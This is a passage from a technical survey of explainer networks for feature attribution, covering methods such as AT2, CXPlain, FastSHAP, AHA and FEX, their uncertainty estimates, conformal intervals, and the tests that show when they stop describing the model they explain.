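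*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) applies a similar idea to the text in a language model's prompt. Users often give a model documents to answer from and want to know which sentences it relied on. A linear model fitted to the results of randomly removing parts of the text, as in LIME, can estimate this, but it takes at least 32 runs of the language model per answer.

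AT2 uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token. The model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are far more informative than others. AT2 learns one coefficient per head and scores a token by summing the attention it receives from each head, weighted by these coefficients. Because it has so few parameters, AT2 is unlikely to memorize its training data.

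Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs. AT2 adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the original answer. This is not regression on attribution labels, since AT2 doesn't compute a target score for any single token. But each token is removed with probability one half, so with unlimited removals and a free choice of scores, the best scores would be Banzhaf values, up to a scale factor. Because correlation ignores scale, a few examples with large scores can't dominate the training.

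AT2 was about as accurate as linear models fitted separately to each answer using many removals, and took less than half the time of a single run. Compared with 32 runs per answer, the time it saves makes up for its training time after about 2,000 answers. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. AT2's main restriction is that it needs the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

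Training an explainer network may be unnecessary if leave-one-out effects are enough. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates these effects for all tokens in a prompt, using a number of evaluations that depends on the desired accuracy but not on the prompt's length. The guarantee requires the model to meet a stability condition. The experiments are consistent with that condition but include only a small retrieval task.

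All of these context methods predict how removing text changes an answer, which doesn't always show where the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal effects reveal the origin of a model's claims. Across six models, removing single passages gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. Fitting a linear model to 64 random removals did no better, with an AUROC of 0.51 on the one model tested. If two passages contain the same fact, or the model has memorized it, removing one passage hardly changes the answer even if the model took the fact from that passage. AT2 also learns from random removals, so fitting its training data more closely would not solve this problem.

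## Estimating how uncertain a predicted attribution is

An explainer network outputs one score per feature but no estimate of how wrong the scores may be. Some of the uncertainty comes from label noise, since a second label for the same input would usually differ from the first. The fitted explainer also has an error, which is the distance between its prediction and the exact attribution target. Label noise, label bias, too few training examples and a network that cannot represent the target all contribute to this error. Even the exact attributions could change if someone retrained the target model on slightly different data.

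In the toy model, labels from one random order scatter around the exact Shapley values for the input (1, 1, 1), and averaging over more orders reduces this noise. Retraining the target model can change the exact values themselves. If features 1 and 2 always had the same value in the training data, the retrained model might use only one of them, and its exact Shapley values would be (1, 0, 0.5) or (0, 1, 0.5). These are the same vectors as the one-order labels, but sampling more orders would not reduce the difference between them, because each is the correct attribution for a different model.

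A customer who wants to know why a bank's model rejected an application only needs to consider the explainer's error. A biologist who uses attributions to find out which genes matter for a disease should also consider how much the attributions would change if the model were retrained. *φ-Table* (2025) lists further sources of variation, such as the background samples that replace removed features. Choosing an attribution method is a separate problem. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey think the question of which one is correct is usually ill-posed.

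### Bootstrap ensembles of explainers

Schwab and Karlen estimate the uncertainty of CXPlain's scores by training $M$ explainers, each on $N$ examples drawn at random with replacement from the $N$ training examples. Each explainer therefore misses about 37% of the training examples. For a new input, a feature's score is the median of the $M$ predictions for that feature. The $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$ quantiles of those predictions are the ends of an interval, and a wide interval indicates an uncertain score.

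With 100 explainers in the ensemble, a 90% interval leaves out roughly the five lowest and five highest predictions. With five explainers, the interval covers at most the range from the lowest prediction to the highest, and a sixth explainer's prediction would fall in that range only two times out of three. The medians also need not add up to 1, although each explainer's shares do. If three explainers predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the medians are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which add up to 0.9.

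The ensemble measures how much a prediction depends on the training sample, including label noise to the extent that it affects the prediction. If (1, 1, 1) occurs 100 times in the training set with a new one-order label each time, an explainer that predicts the average label has a standard error of 0.05 for feature 1, and a 90% bootstrap interval would be about 0.16 wide. Retraining on the same 100 labels with different random seeds would not show this variation, since every explainer would learn the same average.

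Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on 100 MNIST images. They ranked the pixels by how much masking each one lowered the classifier's log-odds, and compared this with the explainer's ranking. A pixel's rank error is the difference between its two ranks. Among the top 2.5% of pixels, interval width correlated positively with rank error. Even an ensemble of five explainers gave a significantly stronger correlation than random uncertainty values, and an ensemble of 100 did significantly better than one of five. However, random values are an easy baseline to beat, and 2.5% of a digit image is only about 20 pixels. If the explainers scored patches of 2 by 2 pixels, as in the main experiment, those 20 pixels have only about five distinct scores.

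A large ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training, and each new explanation takes $M$ forward passes. Schwab and Karlen mention an alternative that needs less compute, Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network and randomly switches off parts of it at prediction time. They expect its uncertainty estimates to be worse in some cases.

### Narrow intervals around wrong scores

The correlation in the MNIST test does not measure coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the exact score. Suppose three predictions are off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their intervals extend 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 to either side. The correlation between error and width is perfect, but none of the intervals contains the exact score. A strong correlation therefore does not show that uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, even if, as Schwab and Karlen reason, well-calibrated estimates should correlate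 strongly with the errors.

Bootstrap intervals also fail when the labels are biased. If the labels are always computed by adding the features in column order, all the ensemble members learn the same wrong scores for (1, 1, 1). The interval for feature 1 then shrinks to the single point 1, although the feature's Shapley value is 0.5. Resampling the training examples cannot reveal the mistake because every example contains it. The MNIST test could not have revealed a bad target either, because masking one patch at a time ranks the patches exactly as CXPlain's labels do.

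Ensemble members can share errors even when their labels are unbiased, because they have the same architecture and mostly the same data. For instance, the retrained MNLI explainers of Yang and colleagues agreed with one another much more than with their labels. An ensemble's spread is therefore more useful for identifying the less certain predictions than for measuring how wrong they are.

### Average error from two noisy labels

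The average error can be measured without exact attributions. On held-out inputs, the squared distance between predictions and unbiased noisy labels equals the true squared error plus the label variance. A second, independent label for each input removes the variance. Let $a$ be the prediction, $\phi$ the exact target, and $\tilde a = \phi + \varepsilon$ and $\tilde a' = \phi + \varepsilon'$ the two labels. Then

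$$(a - \tilde a)^\top (a - \tilde a') = \|a - \phi\|^2 - (a - \phi)^\top(\varepsilon + \varepsilon') + \varepsilon^\top \varepsilon'.$$

If both labels are unbiased and are independent of each other and of the prediction, the last two terms average to zero and only the true squared error remains.

For the toy input (1, 1, 1) and the prediction (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), the product is 0.18 if both one-order labels are (1, 0, 0.5), 0.98 if both are (0, 1, 0.5), and −0.42 if they differ. Two independent labels differ half the time, so the average is (0.18 + 0.98 − 0.42 − 0.42)/4 = 0.08, the true squared error. A single product can be negative and does not reliably estimate the error for its input.

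Estimating the average error with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 800 inputs like this one, with two labels per input and one order per label. With ten orders per label, 26 inputs are enough, and the total number of orders falls from about 1,650 to 520. These figures are for inputs that are all alike. If the explainer's error varies greatly between inputs, the evaluation needs more of them.

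Existing labels are enough if someone has stored the individual orders. A label that averages 20 orders can be split into two independent labels of ten orders each. Using every pair of orders is even better, and is equivalent to taking the squared distance to the full 20-order average and subtracting that average's estimated variance.

The method cannot detect a bias that both labels share. With column-order labels, an explainer that predicts (1, 0, 0.5) gets an estimated error of zero. Making only one of the two labels unbiased does not help, because the difference between the prediction and the other label is still zero. The noise in the two labels must also be independent, so reusing the same random orders for both would add the label variance back into the error estimate.

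### Flagging poor predictions

A good average can hide some very bad predictions. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, try to find these and spend extra queries on them. They propose two ways to score how uncertain a prediction is:

- Deep uncertainty trains 20 explainers with different random seeds and averages the variance of their predictions over the features. It measures only how much the explainer depends on the seed.
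- Learned uncertainty trains a second, small network to predict the squared distance between the explainer's scores and the noisy labels. It needs only one explainer, but the distance includes label noise as well as the explainer's error.

They trained explainers for two kinds of tabular data and two kinds of text, using labels from 12 random orders, and kept the half of the predictions that looked more certain. The table gives the mean squared error against much more accurate Shapley estimates. The errors for the kept half are upper limits, so the last column, which is calculated from the other two, gives lower limits.

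| Data | All predictions | Kept half | Rejected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News articles | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Possibly toxic texts | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The selection works very well for the census records and the toxic texts, where the rejected half has at least eight times the error of the kept half. For news articles, it has only about 1.6 times the error. On both text datasets, sorting the predictions by learned uncertainty worked almost as well as sorting them by measured error.

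Label noise may explain part of that success. Suppose an explainer predicts the toy model's Shapley values perfectly. With 12-order labels, learned uncertainty should still predict a squared distance of 0.042 for (1, 1, 1) and zero for (1, 0, 1), because only the first input has noisy labels. It would therefore flag (1, 1, 1) even though the explainer's prediction is already correct. The reference scores for the texts are also noisy. They come from KernelSHAP with about 8,000 queries, and Yang and colleagues got rather different rankings from run to run with that method. If the texts with noisy labels also have noisy references, a network that has only learned which labels are noisy will appear to detect the explainer's errors.

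Monteiro Paes and colleagues also fit the second network on the same examples they used to train the explainer. If the explainer had memorized those examples' labels, the distances would be too small. Training the second network to predict the two-label product on held-out inputs would fix both problems, because the average product for each input is the true squared error. These training labels would be noisier, though, so the network might need more of them.

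As with Banzhaf values, a low squared error does not guarantee a good ranking. The experiments also include inputs with a high squared error but a high rank correlation.

### Mixing the prediction with a sampled estimate

For a flagged input, the method computes a new sampled estimate $\tilde a$ and returns $\lambda a + (1-\lambda)\tilde a$. It chooses $\lambda$ on separate calibration inputs, with a different value for each level of uncertainty, so that the mixture comes as close as possible to a second sampled estimate $\tilde a'$:

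$$\lambda = \frac{\sum (\tilde a - \tilde a')^\top (\tilde a - a)}{\sum \|\tilde a - a\|^2}.$$

If the estimates are unbiased and independent, the numerator measures the variance $V$ of $\tilde a$, and the denominator measures $V$ plus the explainer's squared error $E$. The weight $\lambda$ on the prediction is then about $V/(E+V)$, and the mixture's expected squared error is $EV/(E+V)$, which is below both $E$ and $V$. For the toy prediction (0.7, 0.3, 0.5) and an estimate from 12 orders, $E$ is 0.08, $V$ is 0.042, $\lambda$ is 0.34, and the mixture's error is 0.027. Subtracting the numerator from the denominator leaves the sum of the two-label products, so this calibration step also estimates the explainer's average error with essentially no extra computation.

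Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that their $\lambda$ is nearly optimal if the second estimate is close to the exact scores. But that estimate only needs to be unbiased and independent of the first, because its noise then adds the same amount to the error of every mixture. The first estimate may be biased. This matters for the tables, where they improved the predictions using KernelSHAP with only 32 queries, fewer than the 58 features of a news article.

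On census records and Yelp reviews, the sampled estimates were more accurate than the explainer's predictions, and a mixture of the two was even more accurate. On the other two datasets, the sampled estimates were less accurate, so replacing the predictions with them increased the error, but mixing the two reduced it. Using a mixture with estimates from 12 random orders for just 20% of Yelp reviews raised the rank correlation from 0.2 to more than 0.3.

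Sampling 12 orders for a text of 100 tokens takes 1,201 queries. If one text in five is sampled this way, the average is about 241 queries per text. That is far fewer than sampling every text would take, but far more than the single forward pass that makes explainer networks attractive.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out examples into intervals with guaranteed coverage. Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, apply it to each feature separately:

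1. They train an explainer on one part of the data.
2. On $n$ other examples, the calibration set, they compute the exact scores and record how far each prediction is from them.
3. They sort these errors for feature $i$ and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $q_i$.
4. For a new input, the interval runs from $a_i(x;\theta) - q_i$ to $a_i(x;\theta) + q_i$.

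The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to take any position in the sorted list of $n+1$ errors. With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q_i$ is the 90th smallest calibration error, and the interval contains the exact score with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the explainer is inaccurate, though the intervals will then be wide.

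The 90% is an average over inputs and over calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage from a particular set typically lies between about 83% and 95%. The intervals can also fail for a whole group. If an explainer is badly wrong about the 5% of patients with a rare disease, its 95% intervals may miss the exact score for every one of them. The guarantee no longer holds if the incoming data change, or if someone retrains the target model but keeps the old explainer and calibration errors.

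Alkhatib and colleagues tested 95% intervals on 30 tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees as the target models and TreeSHAP to compute the calibration scores. With one boosted-tree explainer per feature, the average interval was between 1% and 19% as wide as the range of the TreeSHAP scores, depending on the dataset, with a median of about 7%. A single neural network for all features did much worse, with an average interval wider than the entire range of scores on 14 datasets and 25 times as wide on one of them. Features whose scores hardly vary seem to be responsible, because on that dataset the width falls to 20% of the range for the ten most important features.

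They report the width of the intervals but rely on the theory for coverage instead of measuring it. That is reasonable, although they also used the calibration set to tune the target model, which could make the calibration examples slightly unrepresentative. Predicting the attributions could save little time in this experiment, because TreeSHAP took at most six seconds on any test set.

Dividing the errors by an estimate of each input's difficulty allows wider intervals for harder inputs. The difficulty estimates in this experiment, such as the target model's confidence, did not significantly change the average interval width. The spread of a bootstrap ensemble could also serve as the difficulty estimate, and calibration would then set the scale, which the correlation test does not determine.

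Separate intervals for each score do not guarantee that all the scores are right at once. With 20 features and independent errors, all the 95% intervals would contain their exact scores only 36% of the time. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, therefore give one interval for the similarity between a whole approximate explanation and the exact one. A user can check this interval before trusting the explanation. They tested the method on 20 tabular datasets and report tight intervals, but calibration still requires exact Shapley values.

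*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) avoids that requirement by guaranteeing instead, at a chosen confidence level, that the pixels kept in an explanation preserve the classifier's prediction. For each calibration image, the method keeps only the pixels whose scores exceed a threshold, and finds the highest threshold at which the classifier still predicts the same class. For 90% confidence, it then chooses a threshold no higher than the one found for about 90% of the calibration images. Of five explanation methods tested on six image datasets, FastSHAP preserved the prediction best and kept the smallest regions.

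This guarantee ensures only that the region kept for a new image usually contains a smaller region that is sufficient for the prediction. The additional pixels may favor another class and change the prediction. Recording the highest threshold below which the class never changes would extend the guarantee to the whole region, but might make the regions larger. Even then, the method would not measure how far the scores are from their exact values.

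### What the interval covers when calibration labels are noisy

When calibration labels are noisy, the conformal guarantee applies to a new noisy label, not to the exact score, as *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) points out for conformal prediction in general. Suppose an explainer is perfect and every calibration input is (1, 1, 1). With one-order labels, feature 1's label is always 0.5 away from the prediction, so the interval is [0, 1], the full range of Shapley values feature 1 can have in the toy model. A 90% interval is about [0.2, 0.8] with ten orders per label and [0.42, 0.58] with 100. Because the explainer is perfect, all of this width comes from noise in the labels. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) finds the same problem in ordinary regression and proposes a correction that narrows the intervals.

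Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that calibrating on noisy labels usually makes intervals too wide, so they still cover the true value at least as often as intended. In one experiment, they calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators, aiming for 90% coverage, and its prediction sets included the majority label from about 50 annotators 93% of the time.

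Their theorems for regression are less reassuring for attributions. One assumes that the model already predicts the average noisy label, and another that its estimated range contains the median noisy label. An exact attribution is a fixed number for each input. If the noise is symmetric around that number, either assumption already places it inside the interval. The theorems therefore don't cover an explainer that is systematically wrong.

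A weaker guarantee still holds for such an explainer. Suppose a new label has at least a 50% chance of falling at or above the exact score, and at least a 50% chance of falling at or below it. Then whenever the exact score is above the interval, the label is also above the interval at least half the time, and the same holds below. The interval therefore misses the exact score at most twice as often as it misses the label, so a 95% interval for noisy labels is at least a 90% interval for exact scores.

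Unbiased labels do not always meet this condition. For example, a model might output 1 if any of 100 features is present. For an input with all 100, each feature's exact Shapley value is 0.01, but a one-order label gives 1 to the first feature and 0 to the rest. An explainer that predicts 0 for every feature matches 99% of the labels exactly, so the 95% interval has zero width and never contains 0.01. Biased labels are worse, because the interval can settle around the wrong value however many orders go into each label.

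One remedy is to calibrate on nearly exact labels, but these can take more computation than the explainer itself. Calibration labels with a tenth of the Imagenette explainer's squared error would widen the intervals by only about 5% relative to exact labels, but each would need about 200,000 KernelSHAP samples. Labeling 100 images would take 20 million samples, three times as many as the explainer took in total.

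The two-label estimate gives a rougher bound but takes less computation. If the average squared error for a feature is 0.0004, the error can exceed 0.1 on at most 4% of inputs, since otherwise the average would be higher. This works for any unbiased noise, including the skewed labels in the example with 100 features. The bound is often very loose, and it requires enough held-out inputs to measure the average accurately.

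### Retraining the target model

All these methods treat the target model as fixed. Measuring how attributions would change with retraining requires retraining the model, for example on bootstrap samples of its training data, and explaining the same prediction each time. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses this variation to check intervals that separate robust from fragile claims about which features mattered for a prediction.

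This takes a lot of compute for an explainer network, because each retrained target model needs its own labels and its own explainer. The Imagenette experiment used about 6.7 million queries per explainer, so 20 target models would take about 134 million. For a handful of predictions, computing the attributions directly on each model is better. The spread between explainers would also combine differences between the target models with the explainers' own errors. If the errors are independent of those differences, the two variances add, and two-label estimates could help separate them.

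Some recent methods with similar names estimate uncertainty in other quantities. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) constructs confidence intervals for a feature's average importance across a population. Such an interval can be narrow even when the scores for individual predictions are very uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives intervals for the contribution of whole types of input, such as images or text.

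## Fidelity to the target and fidelity to the model

Error estimates and conformal intervals measure fidelity to the target, which is how close a predicted attribution is to its target. Fidelity to the model is how well the scores describe what the model being explained uses. An explainer can be faithful to the target without being faithful to the model. Even an explainer that reproduces CXPlain's shares exactly can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

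An explainer's predicted score is several steps removed from the model it explains. Someone chooses an attribution target, an estimator produces labels for it, and the explainer network learns to predict those labels. The model may also change afterward. Errors can enter at every step, and no single test detects all of them.

| Step | What can go wrong | Test that can detect it | What the test can miss |
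|---|---|---|---|
| Model to target | The target ignores redundancy, or the model reacts to the blank patches themselves | Remove or keep the top features together; plant a shortcut in a model and look for it in the scores | Problems with the way the test itself removes features |
| Target to label | The estimator is biased | Compare average labels with near-exact scores for a few inputs | A poor target |
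| Label to explainer | The network fits poorly, memorizes labels or meets unfamiliar inputs | Two independent labels for each held-out input | Any bias that both labels share |
| Explainer to current model | The target model has changed since training | Two independent labels from the current model | Any bias that both labels share |

Only the tests in the first row can show that the target itself was a bad choice. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a masking test can give better scores to targets computed by masking.

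Schwarzenberg and colleagues show two sign errors that seem to belong in the third row. One is the negative score for "tormented" in a favorable film review, where the word describes how the lead actor felt about not being taken seriously. The integrated-gradients labels have no random noise, so the error must come from the explainer. In the other example, a classifier predicted that a sentence about a girl running contradicts "A boy runs into a wall", and the explainer gave "running" a negative score where Shapley sampling had not. This case is less clear because the Shapley label came from only 20 random orders and could itself have the wrong sign.

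A reader would probably not notice either mistake. "Tormented" is a negative word, so a negative score looks right. A reader can check by deleting the word and running the classifier once more, which gives the sign of the word's leave-one-out effect. Schwarzenberg and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate prominent errors and don't report how common such errors are.

### Can an explainer be more faithful than its source?

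Schwarzenberg and colleagues write that the evidence and guarantees for an explainer's faithfulness can't exceed the faithfulness of the method that supplied its labels. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the performance of such explainers is "inherently capped by the quality of the proxy explanations".

An explainer can be more accurate than the individual labels it is trained on. Covert and colleagues trained one on noisy KernelSHAP labels, and it was far more accurate than those labels. Noise in individual labels therefore does not limit the explainer's accuracy, but bias in the average label does.

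An explainer can be more faithful to the model than even the average label is. Suppose a linear explainer with a constant term learns the toy model's leave-one-out effects, and all eight inputs are equally common. It can't fit them exactly, because the effect of feature 1 depends on whether feature 2 is present. Its best fit for (1, 1, 1) is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), while the label is (0, 0, 0.5). This error gives the redundant pair some credit, so the explainer's squared distance from the Shapley values is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for the label.

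This is luck. On every input that lacks feature 1 or feature 2, the labels already equal the Shapley values, but the explainer is off by 0.125. Averaged over all eight inputs, the explainer and its labels are equally far from the Shapley values.

A weaker version of the claim holds. Regression pushes the explainer toward the average label, and the explainer learns about the target model only from the labels, apart from anything it inherits by starting as a copy of the classifier. If it describes the model better than the average label does, the improvement comes from the explainer's own tendencies, such as giving similar inputs similar scores. These tendencies can help, as they apparently did when Covert and colleagues' explainer identified mislabeled images better than more accurate estimates of the same data values did. But they can also produce errors like "tormented", so any such improvement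 needs a separate test.

Schwarzenberg and colleagues' wording is close to this version because it concerns evidence and guarantees. Pan and colleagues also apply their claim to FastSHAP, which they mistakenly say relies on labels from SHAP. FastSHAP trains without attribution labels, and its limits come from defining importance as the Shapley value and from its convention for removing features.

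### A changed model with an unchanged explainer

Suppose someone replaces the toy model with one that ignores feature 2. The new model outputs 1 if feature 1 is present, plus 0.5 if feature 3 is present. For (1, 1, 1) the output is still 1.5, but the Shapley values change from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0, 0.5). The explainer takes only the input, so it still predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is now wrong. Computing the Shapley values directly would give the correct scores because it queries the new model.

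Checking that the scores add up to the model's output fails here because the sum and the output are both still 1.5. If the output does change, correcting the sum can hide the problem. For example, suppose the original model is changed to add 1.1 for feature 3 instead of 0.5. The exact values are then (0.5, 0.5, 1.1), but spreading the missing 0.6 equally over the old prediction gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). These scores have the right sum but credit all three features with a change that concerns only feature 3.

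Checking the explainer's loss on a few new labels can miss a change in the target model. With the old model, every one-order label for (1, 1, 1) is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the explainer's prediction, all of it noise. With the new model, which ignores feature 2, every order gives (1, 0, 0.5), which is also at a squared distance of 0.5, but now all of it is error. The loss is the same for both models, while the average of the two-label estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. Anyone who updates a target model should therefore compute this estimate with the new model before continuing to use the old explainer.

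Schinagl and colleagues ran a version of this experiment. They fine-tuned an image classifier, ViT-B/16, for one epoch after adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses. The new classifier recognized 100% of the sunglasses images with a circle. They explained the new classifier with an AHA explainer trained on the original one. The explainer highlighted ordinary features of the class but not the circle. They then adjusted the explainer for up to five steps on the image being explained, using the new classifier's responses, and the attribution gradually moved to the circle.

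The evidence is a set of example images, with no measured success rate, but the failure before refinement is unavoidable because the explainer receives only the image and the class to explain, so its first answer is the same for both classifiers. AHA fails this way even though it uses no attribution labels, so avoiding labels doesn't prevent the failure. Refinement works because it uses the current model, but with three steps an explanation takes about 34 times as long.

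An explainer that reads the model's internal signals can better reflect updates to the model. AT2, for example, uses a language model's current attention weights, so its scores can change after an update, although its learned coefficients may be out of date.

### Randomized weights and borrowed explainers

A parameter-randomization test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanations change. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) cites such tests as evidence against some gradient-based methods, whose maps depend too little on the model. An explainer network that is not retrained fails the test completely, because the target model's weights are not among its inputs. A fairer test would randomize the weights, compute new labels and train a new explainer. This would show whether the training procedure responds to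 the model, but not whether an old explainer is still faithful after the model is updated. The paper reports neither test for its own explainer.

Schinagl and colleagues also trained one explainer for ViT-B/16 and another for ViT-B/32, a related classifier with larger patches, then used each explainer on the other classifier. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on correctly classified images, where higher is better. MDA, the comparison method, optimizes a separate attribution for each image.

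| Classifier tested | AHA made for it | AHA made for the other | MDA made for it | MDA made for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.624 | 0.473 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.612 |

Schinagl and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an existing explainer is a good starting point for a related classifier. It is also a reason to be cautious about the test, because on ViT-B/16 an explainer for a different model scored higher than MDA maps made for ViT-B/16 itself. Two good classifiers probably use much the same evidence in images that they classify correctly, so an explainer can get a high score by locating the objects. On a second measure, which also uses the size of the attribution scores, the same explainer did worse than MDA (0.417 against 0.497).

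The planted circle is a more demanding test because an explainer that has learned only where sunglasses usually are will miss it.

### Unusual inputs and audits

Unusual inputs cause a similar problem even if the model never changes. Suppose features 1 and 2 of the toy model were always present together in the explainer's training data. The explainer could fit every label by giving each feature a score of 0.5, and might then give feature 1 the same score in the input (1, 0, 1), where the correct score is 1. Direct computation needs no similar examples because it queries the model on the new input. If an uncertainty estimate flags the input, the user can switch to direct computation, but the estimate may come from a network that wasn't trained on such inputs either.

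The consequences are more serious for audits, because an auditor who receives only an explainer learns about the model that produced its training labels, which may not be the model that makes the decisions. A company could cause this mismatch deliberately, by training the explainer on a harmless model and deploying a different one, or accidentally, by forgetting to retrain the explainer when the model changes.

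Access to the deployed model helps, but removing features may still give misleading attributions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that hid a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP by making the model behave differently on altered inputs. An explainer trained on such a model would learn the false attributions, and new labels from the same method would match them.

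Their own experiment shows how far a model's behavior on masked inputs can differ from its behavior on ordinary ones. They put a wrapper around a film-review classifier. The wrapper leaves predictions for complete reviews unchanged, but when it detects that the words highlighted by an explanation have been removed, it reports almost no confidence in the original class. For randomly highlighted words, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence after removing the highlighted words, from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME's explanations of the unwrapped classifier scored only 0.38.

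An auditor should therefore use more than one way of changing inputs, including some that the model can't easily recognize as tests. For example, the auditor could replace a loan applicant's postcode with that of a similar applicant.

### The case against attribution labels

Some researchers would rather train the explainer on the model's responses than on another method's scores. The best argument is that those scores depend on a definition of importance that may not suit the model and on an estimator that may be biased. Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on such scores may reproduce the other method's biases. If the aim is to find features whose removal changes the output, one can reward the explainer for finding them.

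Pan and colleagues do this with FEX. For each image, the explainer gives every patch a probability of staying visible. The method draws random masks from these probabilities, runs the classifier on the masked images, and sets each mask's reward to the classifier's confidence divided by the number of visible patches. A policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning, then makes masks with above-average rewards more likely. The method requires only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for models whose gradients are unavailable.

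The table reports tests of FEX on a vision transformer. The first two columns give the classifier's average accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs as patches are removed, with the most important patches removed first in one column and the least important first in the other. The third column gives the explanations' overlap with hand-drawn object outlines in another dataset. AttLRP uses the transformer's internal signals, and RISE averages the results of random masks.

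| Method | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with objects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.659 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.469 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.481 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 | 0.371 |
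| RISE, 100 queries | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.302 |

FEX has the best result in every column when it trains on all 1.3 million images. This training took about five hours on one graphics processor. Pan and colleagues found FastSHAP too slow to train on that many images. When both methods train on 50,000 images, FEX is much better than FastSHAP in the first column and slightly worse in the other two. The advantage over FastSHAP therefore depends heavily on FEX's ability to use more data. The comparison includes no explainer trained by regression on Shapley labels, so it is not evidence that such labels limit performance.

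FEX also uses its own definition of importance. Pan and colleagues compute a feature's importance by taking every subset that contains it, dividing the model's output equally among the features present, and adding up the feature's shares. Suppose a model with two features outputs 1 if feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 gets 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when both are present, for a total of 1.5. Feature 2 gets 0 alone and 0.5 with feature 1. Feature 2 therefore gets a third as much credit as feature 1, even though the model ignores it and its Shapley value is zero.

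The expected reward is highest when the explainer always picks the single mask with the best reward, so training does not optimize for this quantity. In the toy model, keeping only feature 1 or only feature 2 gives a reward of 1, while keeping features 1 and 3 gives 0.75. The scores that maximize the expected reward are therefore (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), and feature 3 scores 0 even though it contributes to the output. Other terms in the loss change this solution, but none is designed to move the scores toward the stated definition.

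The evidence for AHA is stronger because Schinagl and colleagues tested it on measures outside its training loss. One measure, ROAD, fills removed regions with a noisy blend of nearby pixels so that their shape reveals less. On 5,000 images, AHA scored 0.555, compared with 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. AHA also worked on ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, with mixed results. Its deletion score was much better than Grad-CAM's (0.174 against 0.275, lower is better), but its insertion score was worse (0.591 against 0.627, higher is better).

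Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxies for explanation quality, and that the results of both metrics depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Training an explainer on the model's responses removes the estimator and its bias, but someone still has to choose what to reward.

Overlap with objects is weak evidence for either method. In Stalder and colleagues' examples, several attribution methods all indicated that a classifier used the tracks to recognize trains. An explainer that outlined only the train would overlap better with the object but describe the classifier less well.

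### When the explanation contains the prediction

Training without fixed labels has its own danger, which *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated with handwritten digits. The paper studied L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole image and chooses which pixels to reveal, and a predictor predicts the digit from those pixels. With one pixel revealed per image, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy.

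One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode. Jethani and colleagues call this problem "encoding" and prove that such a code is optimal for these methods when the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalizes every additional feature.

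To detect it, they trained a separate evaluation model, EVAL-X, on randomly masked images so that it could not learn the code. EVAL-X's accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. They also proposed REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks in the same way. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. When two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

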